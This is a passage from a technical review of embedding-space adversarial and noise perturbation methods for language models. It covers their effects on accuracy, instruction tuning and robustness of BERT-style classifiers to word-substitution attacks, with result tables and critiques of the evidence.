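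Zuo and colleagues keep perturbations for longer, for example 20 epochs. With a three-step search every ten epochs, their method uses on average 2.2 forward and 1.3 backward passes per update. Training a large translation model this way took about 176 GPU hours, compared with 576 for SMART, which searches for new perturbations at every update. They acknowledge that old perturbations may be weak attacks, but their aim was accuracy on ordinary text.

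Storage is the main drawback, because each perturbation has a full vector for every token. Storing the perturbations for 4.5 million sentence pairs would take about 100 gigabytes. Zuo and colleagues therefore store perturbations for only some of the texts and construct the rest from the stored perturbations of similar texts. The method also saves little computation when fine-tuning lasts only two or three epochs.

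This kind of reuse also appears outside work on accuracy and defence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a method for breaking a model's weights into understandable parts. The method carries one set of adversarial variables from batch to batch and updates it three times on each. The paper calls this efficient "but not principled", because training could trap the search in a poor local optimum. For evaluation, the method starts a new search on every batch and takes more steps.

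## Embedding perturbations as a regulariser

Miyato and colleagues wrote that their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. They wanted to make the classifier's answers more stable around its training texts so that it would do better on new ones.

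### The first results on text

The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, pre-trained as a language model. The IMDB film review dataset had 25,000 labelled training reviews, 50,000 unlabelled reviews and 25,000 test reviews. The baseline, with dropout on the embeddings but no perturbations, had an error rate of 7.39%. One-step adversarial training lowered it to 6.21%, or 295 fewer mistakes on the test set, and virtual adversarial training, which also used the unlabelled reviews, lowered it to 5.91%.

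Random noise helped much less than the adversarial perturbation. It gave an error rate of 7.20% when applied to the labelled reviews and 6.78% when applied to the labelled and unlabelled reviews together.

The error rates on all five data sets, in percent, were:

| Data set | Labelled training texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
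| Elec (electronics reviews) | 24,792 | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 15,564 | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) | 560,000 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | – |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | 9,596 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |

The paper gives no standard deviations. With 25,000 test reviews, an error rate near 7% has a standard error of about 0.16 points. The gains on IMDB are much larger than that, but the difference between 5.91% and 6.09% is about the same size.

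Virtual adversarial training on its own raised the classifier's error on Rotten Tomatoes from 17.9% to 19.1%. Averaged over five random splits, that is only about 13 more errors per test set of 1,066 snippets. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the labelled snippets were too few and too short, so the loss on unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on labelled ones. The virtual adversarial loss does not depend on the correct labels, and a model that gives every text the same answer has a loss of zero. Each update used 64 snippets for the ordinary loss and 512 for the virtual one, and the unlabelled texts came from a different source, Amazon film reviews. Adding the label-based adversarial loss reduced the error to 16.6%.

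### Four later methods

A large pre-trained model can easily overfit a few thousand labelled examples. To prevent this, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, combined two penalties on changes in the model's predictions. One of them is a virtual adversarial term:

L + λ · max KLₛ( f(X), f(X + δ) )

KLₛ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The maximum is over perturbations that change no coordinate by more than 0.00001, and the search for it takes one gradient step from a random start. The other penalty discourages updates that move the predictions far from those made with a running average of earlier weights.

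SMART, which uses an adversarial penalty and a second penalty, raised the accuracy of BERT-base from 84.5 to 85.6 on MNLI and from 63.5 to 71.2 on the much smaller RTE. But RTE accuracy was still 70.8 without the adversarial penalty, a difference of one example in 277, and 71.2 without the other. Either penalty alone may give nearly the whole gain, or both versions may share some other advantage over the baseline, such as better settings. The RTE result is therefore poor evidence that adversarial perturbations in particular help. MNLI is better evidence, since accuracy there fell to 84.8 without the adversarial penalty and only to 85.4 without the other.

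In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of term in pre-training. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and often several words would fit the gap. Their method, ALUM, therefore compares the model's prediction on the perturbed input with its prediction on the original input, rather than with the hidden word. They limited the search for a perturbation to one step to save time.

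"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" compares ALUM with longer ordinary training. A BERT-base model was trained for a million updates, the second half with ALUM. A control model received 1.6 million ordinary updates, which took about as long. On the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, the standard model scored 88.5, the control 89.6 and the ALUM model 90.8. On MNLI, the scores were 84.5, 85.0 and 85.8. Longer training alone thus accounts for about half of the gain on SQuAD and somewhat less on MNLI. RoBERTa-large had already been trained on far more text, and another 100,000 ordinary updates raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2 to 90.3, while the same number with ALUM raised it to 90.9.

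Liu and colleagues also wanted robustness, and ALUM raised scores on several test sets of deliberately misleading texts. But these texts are fixed, so a model that is simply better at the task will also score higher on them. The scores don't measure how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

R3F, the method of Aghajanyan and colleagues, keeps SMART's divergence term but replaces the search with random noise:

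L + λ · KLₛ( f(X), f(X + z) )

R3F draws each coordinate of the perturbation z at random, with a scale of 0.00001. An update takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The method is meant to preserve the general-purpose representations from pre-training, which fine-tuning can degrade. "Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, freezing it, and training a linear classifier on its representations for each of six other tasks. R3F or a variant of it did best on every task.

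The gains in accuracy are less clear. For RoBERTa-large on MNLI, the median over ten runs rose from 90.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 91.1 with R3F. But longer fine-tuning with a corrected optimiser reached 90.8 without noise, and on MRPC the same correction raised the median from 84.4 to 89.1. On the sentiment task SST-2, R3F's median of 96.2 was below the corrected baseline's 96.9, so the paper's claim that its methods "unanimously improve" over both kinds of ordinary fine-tuning doesn't hold for these medians.

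Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, went further and dropped the divergence term as well. They worked on instruction tuning, which trains a language model on example requests and replies. NEFTune adds random noise to the embeddings and then trains on the ordinary loss, so it needs no extra passes. Every coordinate of the noise is a random number between −1 and 1, multiplied by

α / √(Ld)

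where L is the number of tokens and d the number of coordinates per token. The whole noise vector then has a length of about α/√3, whatever the length of the text. For α = 5, 10 and 15, this is about 2.9, 5.8 and 8.7.

"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the instruction data set Alpaca, with and without random noise added to the embeddings. It tested the models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The noise raised the share of wins from 29.79% to 64.69%, and from 57.71% to 72.80% when averaged over four instruction data sets. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

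The table sets these methods beside FreeLB. Radii under different norms are not directly comparable.

| Method | Training loss | Gradient steps | Size of perturbation | Stated aim | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Average loss over K perturbed versions | 2 or 3 | L2 radius 0.15 to 0.6 | Accuracy on language tasks | GLUE, BERT-base: 78.3 to 79.4 |
| SMART | Ordinary loss + worst-case divergence + penalty on large updates | 1 | L∞ radius 0.00001 | Less overfitting in fine-tuning | MNLI, BERT-base: 84.5 to 85.6 |
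| ALUM | Ordinary loss + worst-case divergence | 1 | L∞ radius 0.00001 | Accuracy and robustness | MNLI, BERT-base: 85.0 to 85.8 at similar training time |
| R3F | Ordinary loss + divergence under noise | 0 | Noise scale 0.00001 per coordinate | Keeping pre-trained representations | MNLI, RoBERTa-large: 90.8 to 91.1 over the corrected baseline |
| NEFTune | Ordinary loss at noisy embeddings | 0 | L2 length about 2.9 to 8.7 | Better replies to instructions | AlpacaEval, LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca: 29.8% to 64.7% |

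### Does the adversarial direction matter?

Adversarial training differs from training on noisy examples, although Miyato and colleagues say the two are commonly confused. Random noise is nearly orthogonal to the gradient. For an average film review, whose embeddings have 61,184 dimensions in total, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√61,184, or 0.004. To first order, noise therefore changes the loss by about 0.4% as much as an adversarial perturbation of the same length, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

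The results on their labelled reviews fit this argument, since noise gave only 16% of the improvement from adversarial training. With the unlabelled reviews included, though, noise gave about 40% of the improvement from virtual adversarial training, far more than near-orthogonality would suggest. The size of the noise may partly explain this. They describe it as Gaussian noise "with scaled norm, on each embedding", so it is unclear whether its total length matched that of the adversarial perturbation.

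R3F is harder to reconcile with the argument because its noise is so small. Suppose RoBERTa-large gives two answers to a 30-token text equal probability, and is so sensitive that moving the embeddings by 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the difference between the answers' scores by 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 per coordinate typically moves the embeddings by only 0.00001 along that direction, so the difference shifts by 0.001. The divergence is then about 0.00000025, and even with R3F's largest weight for GLUE, λ = 5, the penalty is around a millionth. A perturbation that moves all 30,720 coordinates by 0.00001 in the most damaging direction could shift the difference by up to 0.175, which would make the divergence up to about 30,000 times larger.

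By this arithmetic, SMART should have a real effect and R3F almost none, yet Aghajanyan and colleagues report that R3F does as well or better. Dropout could explain this. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 on GLUE, and if the two forward passes zero different values in the network, the predictions will differ even without noise. The penalty would then mostly train the network to make the same predictions under different dropout masks. A run with the noise set to zero would show whether this is the cause, but they don't report one. The same effect might have improved the results that Miyato and colleagues got with noise on unlabelled reviews.

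ALUM's perturbations may also be close to random noise. SMART rescales the gradient before taking a step, but ALUM's printed algorithm multiplies the raw gradient by 0.001. The gradient of the divergence is tiny near the original text, so in the example above, the step would add about 0.000025 to a random start about 0.00175 long. Unless ALUM's code rescales the gradient, the search hardly changes the direction of the noise.

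R3F's reported advantage over FreeLB also depends on an uneven comparison. On the grammar task CoLA, Aghajanyan and colleagues compared their best result from ten runs, 71.2, with FreeLB's published median from five runs, 71.1. R3F's median was lower than FreeLB's. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) still left FreeLB and SMART out of its baselines on the grounds that R3F had outperformed them.

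NEFTune uses much larger noise. Jain and colleagues took its scaling rule from Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB, which starts each search from noise of the same form and never trains on the result of its last step. With K = 1, FreeLB would therefore train only on the random start, which is NEFTune. The two methods differ in whether the model also trains on points reached by gradient steps.

Jain and colleagues compared FreeLB with NEFTune by fine-tuning LLaMA-1-7B on the instruction data set Evol-Instruct, with ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.30% without perturbations, 63.48% for FreeLB with tuned settings, and 67.45% for NEFTune. FreeLB's gain is about ten requests out of 805, which could be chance. On this measure, FreeLB's gradient steps didn't help and may have hurt.

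Random noise may come closer to the effect of a worst-case perturbation in instruction tuning than in review classification. In virtual adversarial training, the divergence caused by the worst perturbation depends on the largest eigenvalue of H, while the average divergence caused by noise depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues. If m of the n eigenvalues are equally large and the rest are zero, noise of the same length produces on average m/n of the worst-case divergence. Classifying a review into two classes gives m = 1. A reply of several hundred tokens involves a separate prediction for each token, with tens of thousands of options, so m can be far larger. This is only a guess from the formula, and confirming it would require measuring the eigenvalues.

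The size of NEFTune's gain is uncertain. Jain and colleagues used one random seed per run and reported the best of three noise levels, which they chose on AlpacaEval itself. The gain also depends on the judge. On Alpaca, it was 35 points with GPT-4 as the judge but 14 with ChatGPT (from 48.26% to 62.55%). The researchers also rated 140 pairs of replies themselves, in a random order meant to hide which model wrote each reply. Leaving out ties, they preferred NEFTune in 74.6% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 92.8%.

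NEFTune also makes replies longer, and AlpacaEval's judges tend to prefer longer replies. On Alpaca, the average length rose from 375 to 1,062 characters. When Jain and colleagues prevented an ordinary LLaMA-1 model from ending its replies early, the average rose to 1,111 characters, but the win rate rose only from 32.36% to 38.58%. NEFTune's was 61.99%. However, forcing a model to continue may well produce padding. Asking for long and comprehensive replies raised the win rate more, to 48.01%, but those replies averaged only 621 characters. Length probably explains part of NEFTune's gain, but neither control shows how much.

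Perturbing in the adversarial direction thus mostly works better than noise for classification, but noise worked better in the one direct comparison on chat replies. None of these text experiments varied the direction while holding the perturbation's length, the number of passes and the dropout mask fixed.

### Tests since 2025

Researchers still use NEFTune. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) combines it with LoRA to find names, dates and sums of money in 1,693 financial sentences. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

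Later work on instruction tuning also finds that the benefit depends on how it is measured. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) notes that NEFTune improves replies but does not raise scores on the standard multiple-choice benchmarks, as Jain and colleagues had found. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) combines the noise with a method that also trains the model to predict the requests. The combination generally raised AlpacaEval win rates, by 13.31 points on one data set. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which covers the same experiment, calls NEFTune's benefits "context-dependent".

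Adding noise to other layers gives similarly uneven results. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that moderate noise in selected layers often beat fine-tuning without noise, though not in every configuration. If researchers try many configurations, some will beat the baseline by luck. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (2026) reports that training the perturbation together with the model gives more stable performance on text unlike the training data.

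*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) is the most direct re-test of one-step adversarial training. It uses a single sign-gradient step with an L∞ radius of 0.0001, and trains with LoRA and two other methods that change only a small share of the weights. For BERT-base with LoRA on a fifth of the training data from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, adversarial training raised the score by 2.3 points, from 82.5 to 84.8. With all the training data, the gain was 0.2 points, which is within the spread between runs.

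On a small subset of Banking77 with a different model, DeBERTa-v3, Cohen and colleagues report a gain of 23.6 points for LoRA but only 1.3 for fine-tuning all the weights. They suggest that adversarial training works better when few weights can change. The larger gain could also mean that the LoRA baseline hadn't finished learning, in which case the perturbation would be speeding up training rather than preventing overfitting.

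On BLESS, a task of classifying how two words are related, the adversarial step made almost no difference. Accuracy was 89.81% without perturbations, 89.83% with the adversarial step and 89.08% with NEFTune.

For generating answers, they found perturbations of embeddings less effective and replaced them with altered texts written by GPT-5.2. They compared this with the earlier methods after training on only 200 examples, using LLaMA-3.2-1B for SQuAD and LLaMA-2-7B for TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets:

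| Training method | SQuAD, exact match | TweetQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 58.92 | 68.09 |
| NEFTune | 59.72 | 69.34 |
| FreeLB | 57.00 | 76.57 |
| SMART | 52.64 | 66.71 |
| Altered texts from GPT-5.2 | 59.84 | 80.81 |

FreeLB was worse than ordinary training on SQuAD but more than eight points better on TweetQA. SMART lowered the score on both tasks, although it did so well on GLUE. With so few training examples, the methods' ranking could easily change on another task, but the table gives no reason to expect the gains on BERT to carry over to generation.

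### Why accuracy rises on text when it fell on images

Much of the contrast comes from the choice of radius. Researchers who defend image classifiers fix the radius in advance, according to what an attacker might do, whereas Miyato and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on held-out reviews. Training with a very small radius is close to ordinary training, so a well-tuned regulariser should rarely do much harm. Adversarial perturbations also help image models when the aim is accuracy, as virtual adversarial training did on CIFAR-10.

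Cohen and colleagues varied the perturbation radius on 1,000 examples from Banking77. Under the L∞ norm, accuracy rose from 67.4% at a radius of 0.00001 to 72.9% at 0.0001, then fell to 63.0% at 0.001 and 4.4% at 0.01. This fits the constructed example by Tsipras and colleagues, where accuracy and robustness conflict because the attacker can reverse the weak features. A much smaller perturbation can't reverse them. Of all the explanations, this one has the most direct support.

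The gains are larger when the fine-tuning set is small. With BERT-base, SMART added 7.7 points on RTE (2,500 training examples), 4.4 on CoLA (8,500) and 1.1 on MNLI (393,000). Given the ablation, the RTE figure is weak evidence for the perturbation itself, but Cohen and colleagues' results on Banking77 follow the same pattern. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that adversarial training helped image classifiers when there were few training images. Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also lowered the error on DBpedia, which has 560,000 labelled pages, and ALUM helped in pre-training on 13 gigabytes of text.

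Researchers most often explain the regularising effect of perturbations as smoothing. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning for language models, describes the usual idea as "local averaging", in which training on small perturbations makes a model less sensitive to sharp, brittle parts of the loss surface. One-step adversarial training reduces this sensitivity by penalising the gradient.

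Jain and colleagues found some signs of reduced overfitting. After training on Alpaca, the NEFTune model had a clearly higher loss on Alpaca than the ordinary model but a slightly lower one on Evol-Instruct, and it copied less wording from the training replies. However, they write that they have no conclusive understanding of why the method works. Smoothness didn't track accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' test on MRPC, where the model with the largest median rise in loss was the most accurate. Smoothness should also help images as much as text, so it can explain why a small perturbation helps but not why text differs from images.

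The separation of words with opposite meanings is specific to language. Virtual adversarial training moved "bad" from 3rd to 21st among the neighbours of "good", and ordinary adversarial training had a similar effect. Noise on the labelled reviews separated the two words much less and hardly improved accuracy. Li and Qiu's results with stored perturbations also suggest that some of the gain comes from better embeddings.

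NEFTune doesn't seem to work this way. When Jain and colleagues froze the embeddings during training, the win rate on Alpaca was 61.06%, close to the 62.55% with trainable embeddings and far above the 48.26% without noise. Separating words may matter for deciding whether a review is favourable but have little effect on how a model writes its replies.

Liu and colleagues offer two further hypotheses. One is that unlabelled text lets models be both accurate and robust, but Miyato and colleagues' label-based method improved accuracy without using unlabelled text in the adversarial loss. The other, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work, is that perturbed embeddings stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do. Barham and Feizi's results are evidence against this being important, since more natural perturbations made almost no difference to accuracy.

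## Does embedding-space training protect against word substitutions?

Experiments have produced very different results. In one study, perturbing embeddings during training made a film-review classifier easier for TextFooler to fool. In another, it raised accuracy under the same attack to more than 40 points above that of undefended BERT. Most of the work dates from 2021 to 2024 and uses BERT, a very small model by the standards of 2026. The experiments also differ in the size of the perturbation, the number of steps, the length of training and the rules for the attacker.

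### Three steps in a very small ball

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, trained BERT on IMDB film reviews with three gradient steps and an L2 radius of 0.003. They compared this with discrete adversarial training, where the model trains on texts that an attack has altered, and with back-translation, which adds copies of the training reviews translated into another language and back. They ran four word-substitution attacks on each model and measured attack success, the percentage of texts on which the attack worked, so lower is better.

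| Training | Accuracy on IMDB | Accuracy on Yelp reviews | Average attack success | Minutes for four epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 91.24 | 63.8 | 79 |
| Embedding perturbations | 93.80 | 92.11 | 66.2 | 158 |
| Texts altered by A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 59.5 | 1,601 |
| Texts altered by A2T, with words from a language model | 92.70 | 89.15 | 49.2 | 1,494 |
| Texts altered by BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 52.6 | 1,495 |
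| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 41.6 | 211 |

Embedding perturbations gave the best accuracy on ordinary reviews, with about 78 more of the 25,000 test reviews classified correctly, but made the model slightly easier to attack. Discrete training made the model harder to attack, but it lowered accuracy by almost a point and took about ten times as long as embedding perturbations. On IMDB, back-translation made the model more resistant to the attacks than any of the adversarial methods did, and it took about an eighth as long as the discrete ones. Altinisik and colleagues nevertheless call training on altered texts indispensable for language models.

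The effect varied widely between the attacks in this average. Embedding perturbations raised TextFooler's success from 80.6% to 94.7% and lowered A2T's from 59.5% to 43.0%. A2T chooses which words to replace by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, and training on perturbations tends to shrink that gradient. This may have made A2T worse at choosing words without affecting TextFooler's choices in the same way, since TextFooler ranks words by deleting them. On MR, a set of short review snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, average attack success fell slightly, from 62.0% to 60.5%.

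This training may not actually have used three steps. Three steps should multiply the running time by about four or five, but it only doubled, and the paper mentions a single additional backward pass.

The small radius is probably the main reason the protection is weak. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) gives the average distance between two word embeddings in BERT-base as 1.48. A radius of 0.003 is 0.2% of that, so training at this radius makes the model stable over only a tiny fraction of the distance that a word replacement covers.

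### Removing the limit on length

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten existing defences on BERT under the same rules. The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an AGNEWS news item and 10% of those in an IMDB review. The attacker had up to 50 candidate replacements for each word and 50 queries for each word of the text, and the altered text's similarity score with the original had to stay above 0.84. The defenders had no access to the attacker's synonyms. Each attack ran on 1,000 random test texts.

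They also introduced FreeLB++, which removes FreeLB's projection back into the norm ball and takes more steps (30 on AGNEWS and 10 on IMDB). The table shows percent accuracy on clean text and under three attacks.

| Training | AGNEWS, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
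| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ did best in every column except BERT-Attack on AGNEWS, where it scored 2.1 points below FreeLB. It also kept or improved accuracy on ordinary text, whereas adversarial training usually makes image models less accurate on unaltered images.

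Without the projection, the number of steps limits how far the perturbation can go. Each step adds a vector of length α, so by the triangle inequality

‖δₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖δₜ‖ + α

After K steps from zero, this gives

‖δ‖ ≤ Kα

A random starting point adds its own length to the perturbation. K steps of length α add up to Kα only if the gradient never changes direction. If every step is at right angles to the perturbation so far, the length is α√K, so 30 steps take it only about 5.5 step lengths from the text. In either case, raising K with α fixed enlarges the region that the search can reach, so K in FreeLB++ controls the radius of the search as well as its thoroughness.

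Li and colleagues also varied the radius directly:

| Radius | PGD, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

The last two rows are identical, so the perturbations evidently never grew longer than 1. Most of PGD's improvement came between radii of 0.01 and 0.1. FreeLB's clean accuracy fell by half a point between the smallest and the largest radius, and its accuracy against BERT-Attack fell slightly, so its results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both increase with the radius.

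The comparison may also make FreeLB look weaker than it is. Li and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues for a usual radius of 0.01, but Zhu and colleagues used radii of 0.15 to 0.6 on GLUE. FreeLB scored 31.6% under TextFooler in the main comparison, close to the 30.5% it scored here with a radius of 0.01. Some of FreeLB++'s advantage could therefore come from a baseline with an unusually small radius.

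When Li and colleagues removed the projection and varied the number of steps, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both FreeLB++ and PGD. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD, so someone who wants a regulariser would use fewer steps than someone who wants a defence. Li and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a short search covers too little of the embedding space, while a very long one produces examples that no longer resemble the original text. This explanation concerns the distance the search covers rather than the number of gradients.

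### How well the gains hold up

Two later papers tested FreeLB++ again. Several of the researchers who devised FreeLB++ co-wrote *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022), and a separate group, Formento and colleagues, wrote the other paper. The table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler, with similar limits on the attacker.

| Test | Data set | Steps | Ordinary training | FreeLB++ |
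|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AGNEWS | 30 | 19.1 | 51.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | AGNEWS | 10 | 23.9 | 47.6 |
| Formento and colleagues | AGNEWS | 30 | 30.4 | 52.8 |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | 10 | 10.3 | 45.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | IMDB | 10 | 26.9 | 48.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | SST-2 | 10 | 19.9 | 33.8 |
| Formento and colleagues | SST-2 | 30 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Formento and colleagues | MR | 30 | 13.8 | 16.4 |

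The gain on news topics holds up well in the later tests, though it is smaller, mainly because undefended BERT scored higher there. On IMDB, the undefended model's scores differ by 16.6 points between the two tests, while FreeLB++'s differ by only 2.9, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline's score.

The protection is much weaker on short sentiment texts. The gain on MR is 13 texts out of 500, which could be chance. Protection may be weaker there because the sentiment of a short review often depends on one or two words, while a news item contains many clues to its topic. Formento and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.2 points on all three data sets, whereas Xu and colleagues saw it rise slightly on theirs. Training on MR this way took about 13 times as long as ordinary training.

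### One long step

Yang and colleagues instead used a single step of length 0.2 and trained for 30 epochs. Each search starts from a small perturbation, about 0.03 long, whose coordinates have random sizes but keep the signs of the same text's perturbation from the previous epoch. The idea is that the earlier direction is still useful, which makes this a better starting point than pure noise.

| Training | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | AGNEWS, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
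|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 94.9 | 20.5 | 6.5 |
| PGD, five steps | 95.0 | 26.3 | 21.3 | 94.8 | 37.2 | 32.8 |
| One step, random start | 94.9 | 67.3 | 49.8 | 95.2 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| One step, earlier direction | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.1 | 95.1 | 62.3 | 48.0 |

Starting from the earlier direction contributes little. With a random start, one-step training reached 67.3% on IMDB under TextFooler, and on AGNEWS the random start was slightly better against BERT-Attack. Reusing old perturbations didn't hurt much either, since accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was still 64.0% when Yang and colleagues computed new ones only every third epoch. The method seems to work without a very precise search.

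The 44.5-point lead for one step over five isn't decisive, because the two numbers come from different experiments. Yang and colleagues copied the results for PGD and for ordinary training from the paper on Flooding-X, a defence that stops the training loss from falling to zero. That PGD run lasted 10 epochs and the one-step run lasted 30, which takes the same number of passes, but the two methods did not share a fixed radius. Yang and colleagues also drew their own random sample of 800 test texts for the attacks.

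PGD's 26.3% is therefore weak evidence about the value of extra steps. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, the 2025 paper discussed earlier, multi-step training did slightly better than one step from a random start when both ran for 30 epochs. Shorter training or other differences between the two experiments could explain part of PGD's deficit here.

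### Radius, steps or epochs

These results are compatible if perturbation size matters more than the number of steps. Altinisik and colleagues used a tiny radius and got no protection on average. In Li and colleagues' experiment, PGD with a radius of 0.01 reached 21.8% under TextFooler, hardly more than the 19.1% for undefended BERT. Extra steps help little if the projection keeps returning the perturbation to such a small ball. Yang and colleagues allowed a perturbation of about 0.2 and did well with one step.

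The evidence in favour of many steps, by contrast, comes mostly from experiments that also increased the distance. Xu and colleagues varied the number of FreeLB++ steps on the SST-2 validation set:

| Steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.5 | 24.7 |
| 5 | 93.1 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 92.2 | 33.8 |
| 15 | 91.1 | 36.2 |

Accuracy under attack rose with every increase in the number of steps, but so did the maximum length of the perturbation, which was five times as large with 15 steps as with 3. The table doesn't show whether a single step of the same total length would have done as well, and neither does Li and colleagues' peak at 30 steps.

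Yang and colleagues found that larger perturbations are not always better when they varied the length of their single step from 0.1 to 1.0. Accuracy under TextFooler peaked at 0.2 and fell well below that at larger values, though even the worst setting beat all their baselines. Clean accuracy stayed almost constant up to 0.4 and then declined. One step may become unreliable at larger radii because the loss surface curves, in which case extra steps would make a large radius usable. Large perturbations might also produce inputs too unlike real text, whatever the number of steps. I expect both effects occur, but these experiments don't measure either.

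Results also depend on how long the model is trained. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack increased rapidly at first and levelled off after about 30 epochs on two of their three data sets. Xu and colleagues trained with FreeLB++ on SST-2 for 40 epochs and saw accuracy under attack drop clearly toward the end. Two methods could therefore rank differently after 10 epochs than after 30.

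A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would fix the total length at, say, 0.3 and divide it into 1, 3, 10 or 30 equal steps. It would need to compare the step counts both at equal epochs and at equal computation, because the two comparisons test different things.

Even the perturbations that worked were short compared with a word replacement. A length of 0.2 for the whole text is 14% of the average distance between two BERT embeddings. As in the earlier estimate for BERT-tiny, replacing several words probably moves a text well outside the region the model trained on. If embedding-space training helps, presumably a model whose output is stable near the original text also has output that changes more slowly farther away. This isn't guaranteed, which may be why the benefit varies so much between data sets.

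### Training on real words

Discrete adversarial training avoids the distance problem by training the model on actual word substitutions. Finding these substitutions takes extra computation, and the model may learn to resist only the attack that produced them. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding altered texts to the training set raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6% on AGNEWS, a larger gain than FreeLB's, but accuracy under BERT-Attack on IMDB rose only from 5.8% to 7.4%.

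Formento and colleagues got even less from adding altered texts to the training data. When they added TextFooler-altered versions of a tenth of the MR training texts, accuracy under the same attack was 11.8%, compared with 13.8% for undefended BERT. Their own method uses the same kind of altered texts but adds a penalty on the distance between the model's representations of original and altered texts, taken as two groups. This raised accuracy to 39.0%, in about a quarter of the time that FreeLB++ took. Accuracy was 40.0% when the training replacements came from BERT-Attack instead of TextFooler, so the method doesn't seem to depend on knowing the attacker's word list.

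### Regions of synonyms

A compromise between the two approaches is to perturb embeddings but let the synonyms determine the shape of the region. ASCC and DNE, two methods from 2020 and 2021, replace the norm ball with the convex hull of a word and its synonyms. This is the set of all weighted averages

w₀v₀ + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

where v₀ is the embedding of the word itself, v₁ to vₙ are those of its synonyms, and the weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. Setting one weight to 1 gives an actual word, and other weights give points in between. ASCC searches for the most damaging weights by following the gradient.

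In principle, this solves several problems with the norm ball. The region includes every listed synonym, however distant, and doesn't have to include a nearby word with the opposite meaning. Each word has its own region, so the model trains against any number of replacements at once. Sato and colleagues similarly used directions toward neighbouring words, but the weights on those directions could be negative and the neighbours didn't have to be synonyms.

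The method works well when the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. Yang, Wang and He tested ASCC on IMDB with a small convolutional network and the greedy attack PWWS. The defense and the attack used the same list of at most eight synonyms per word. ASCC raised accuracy under attack from 0.6% to 74.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.8%.

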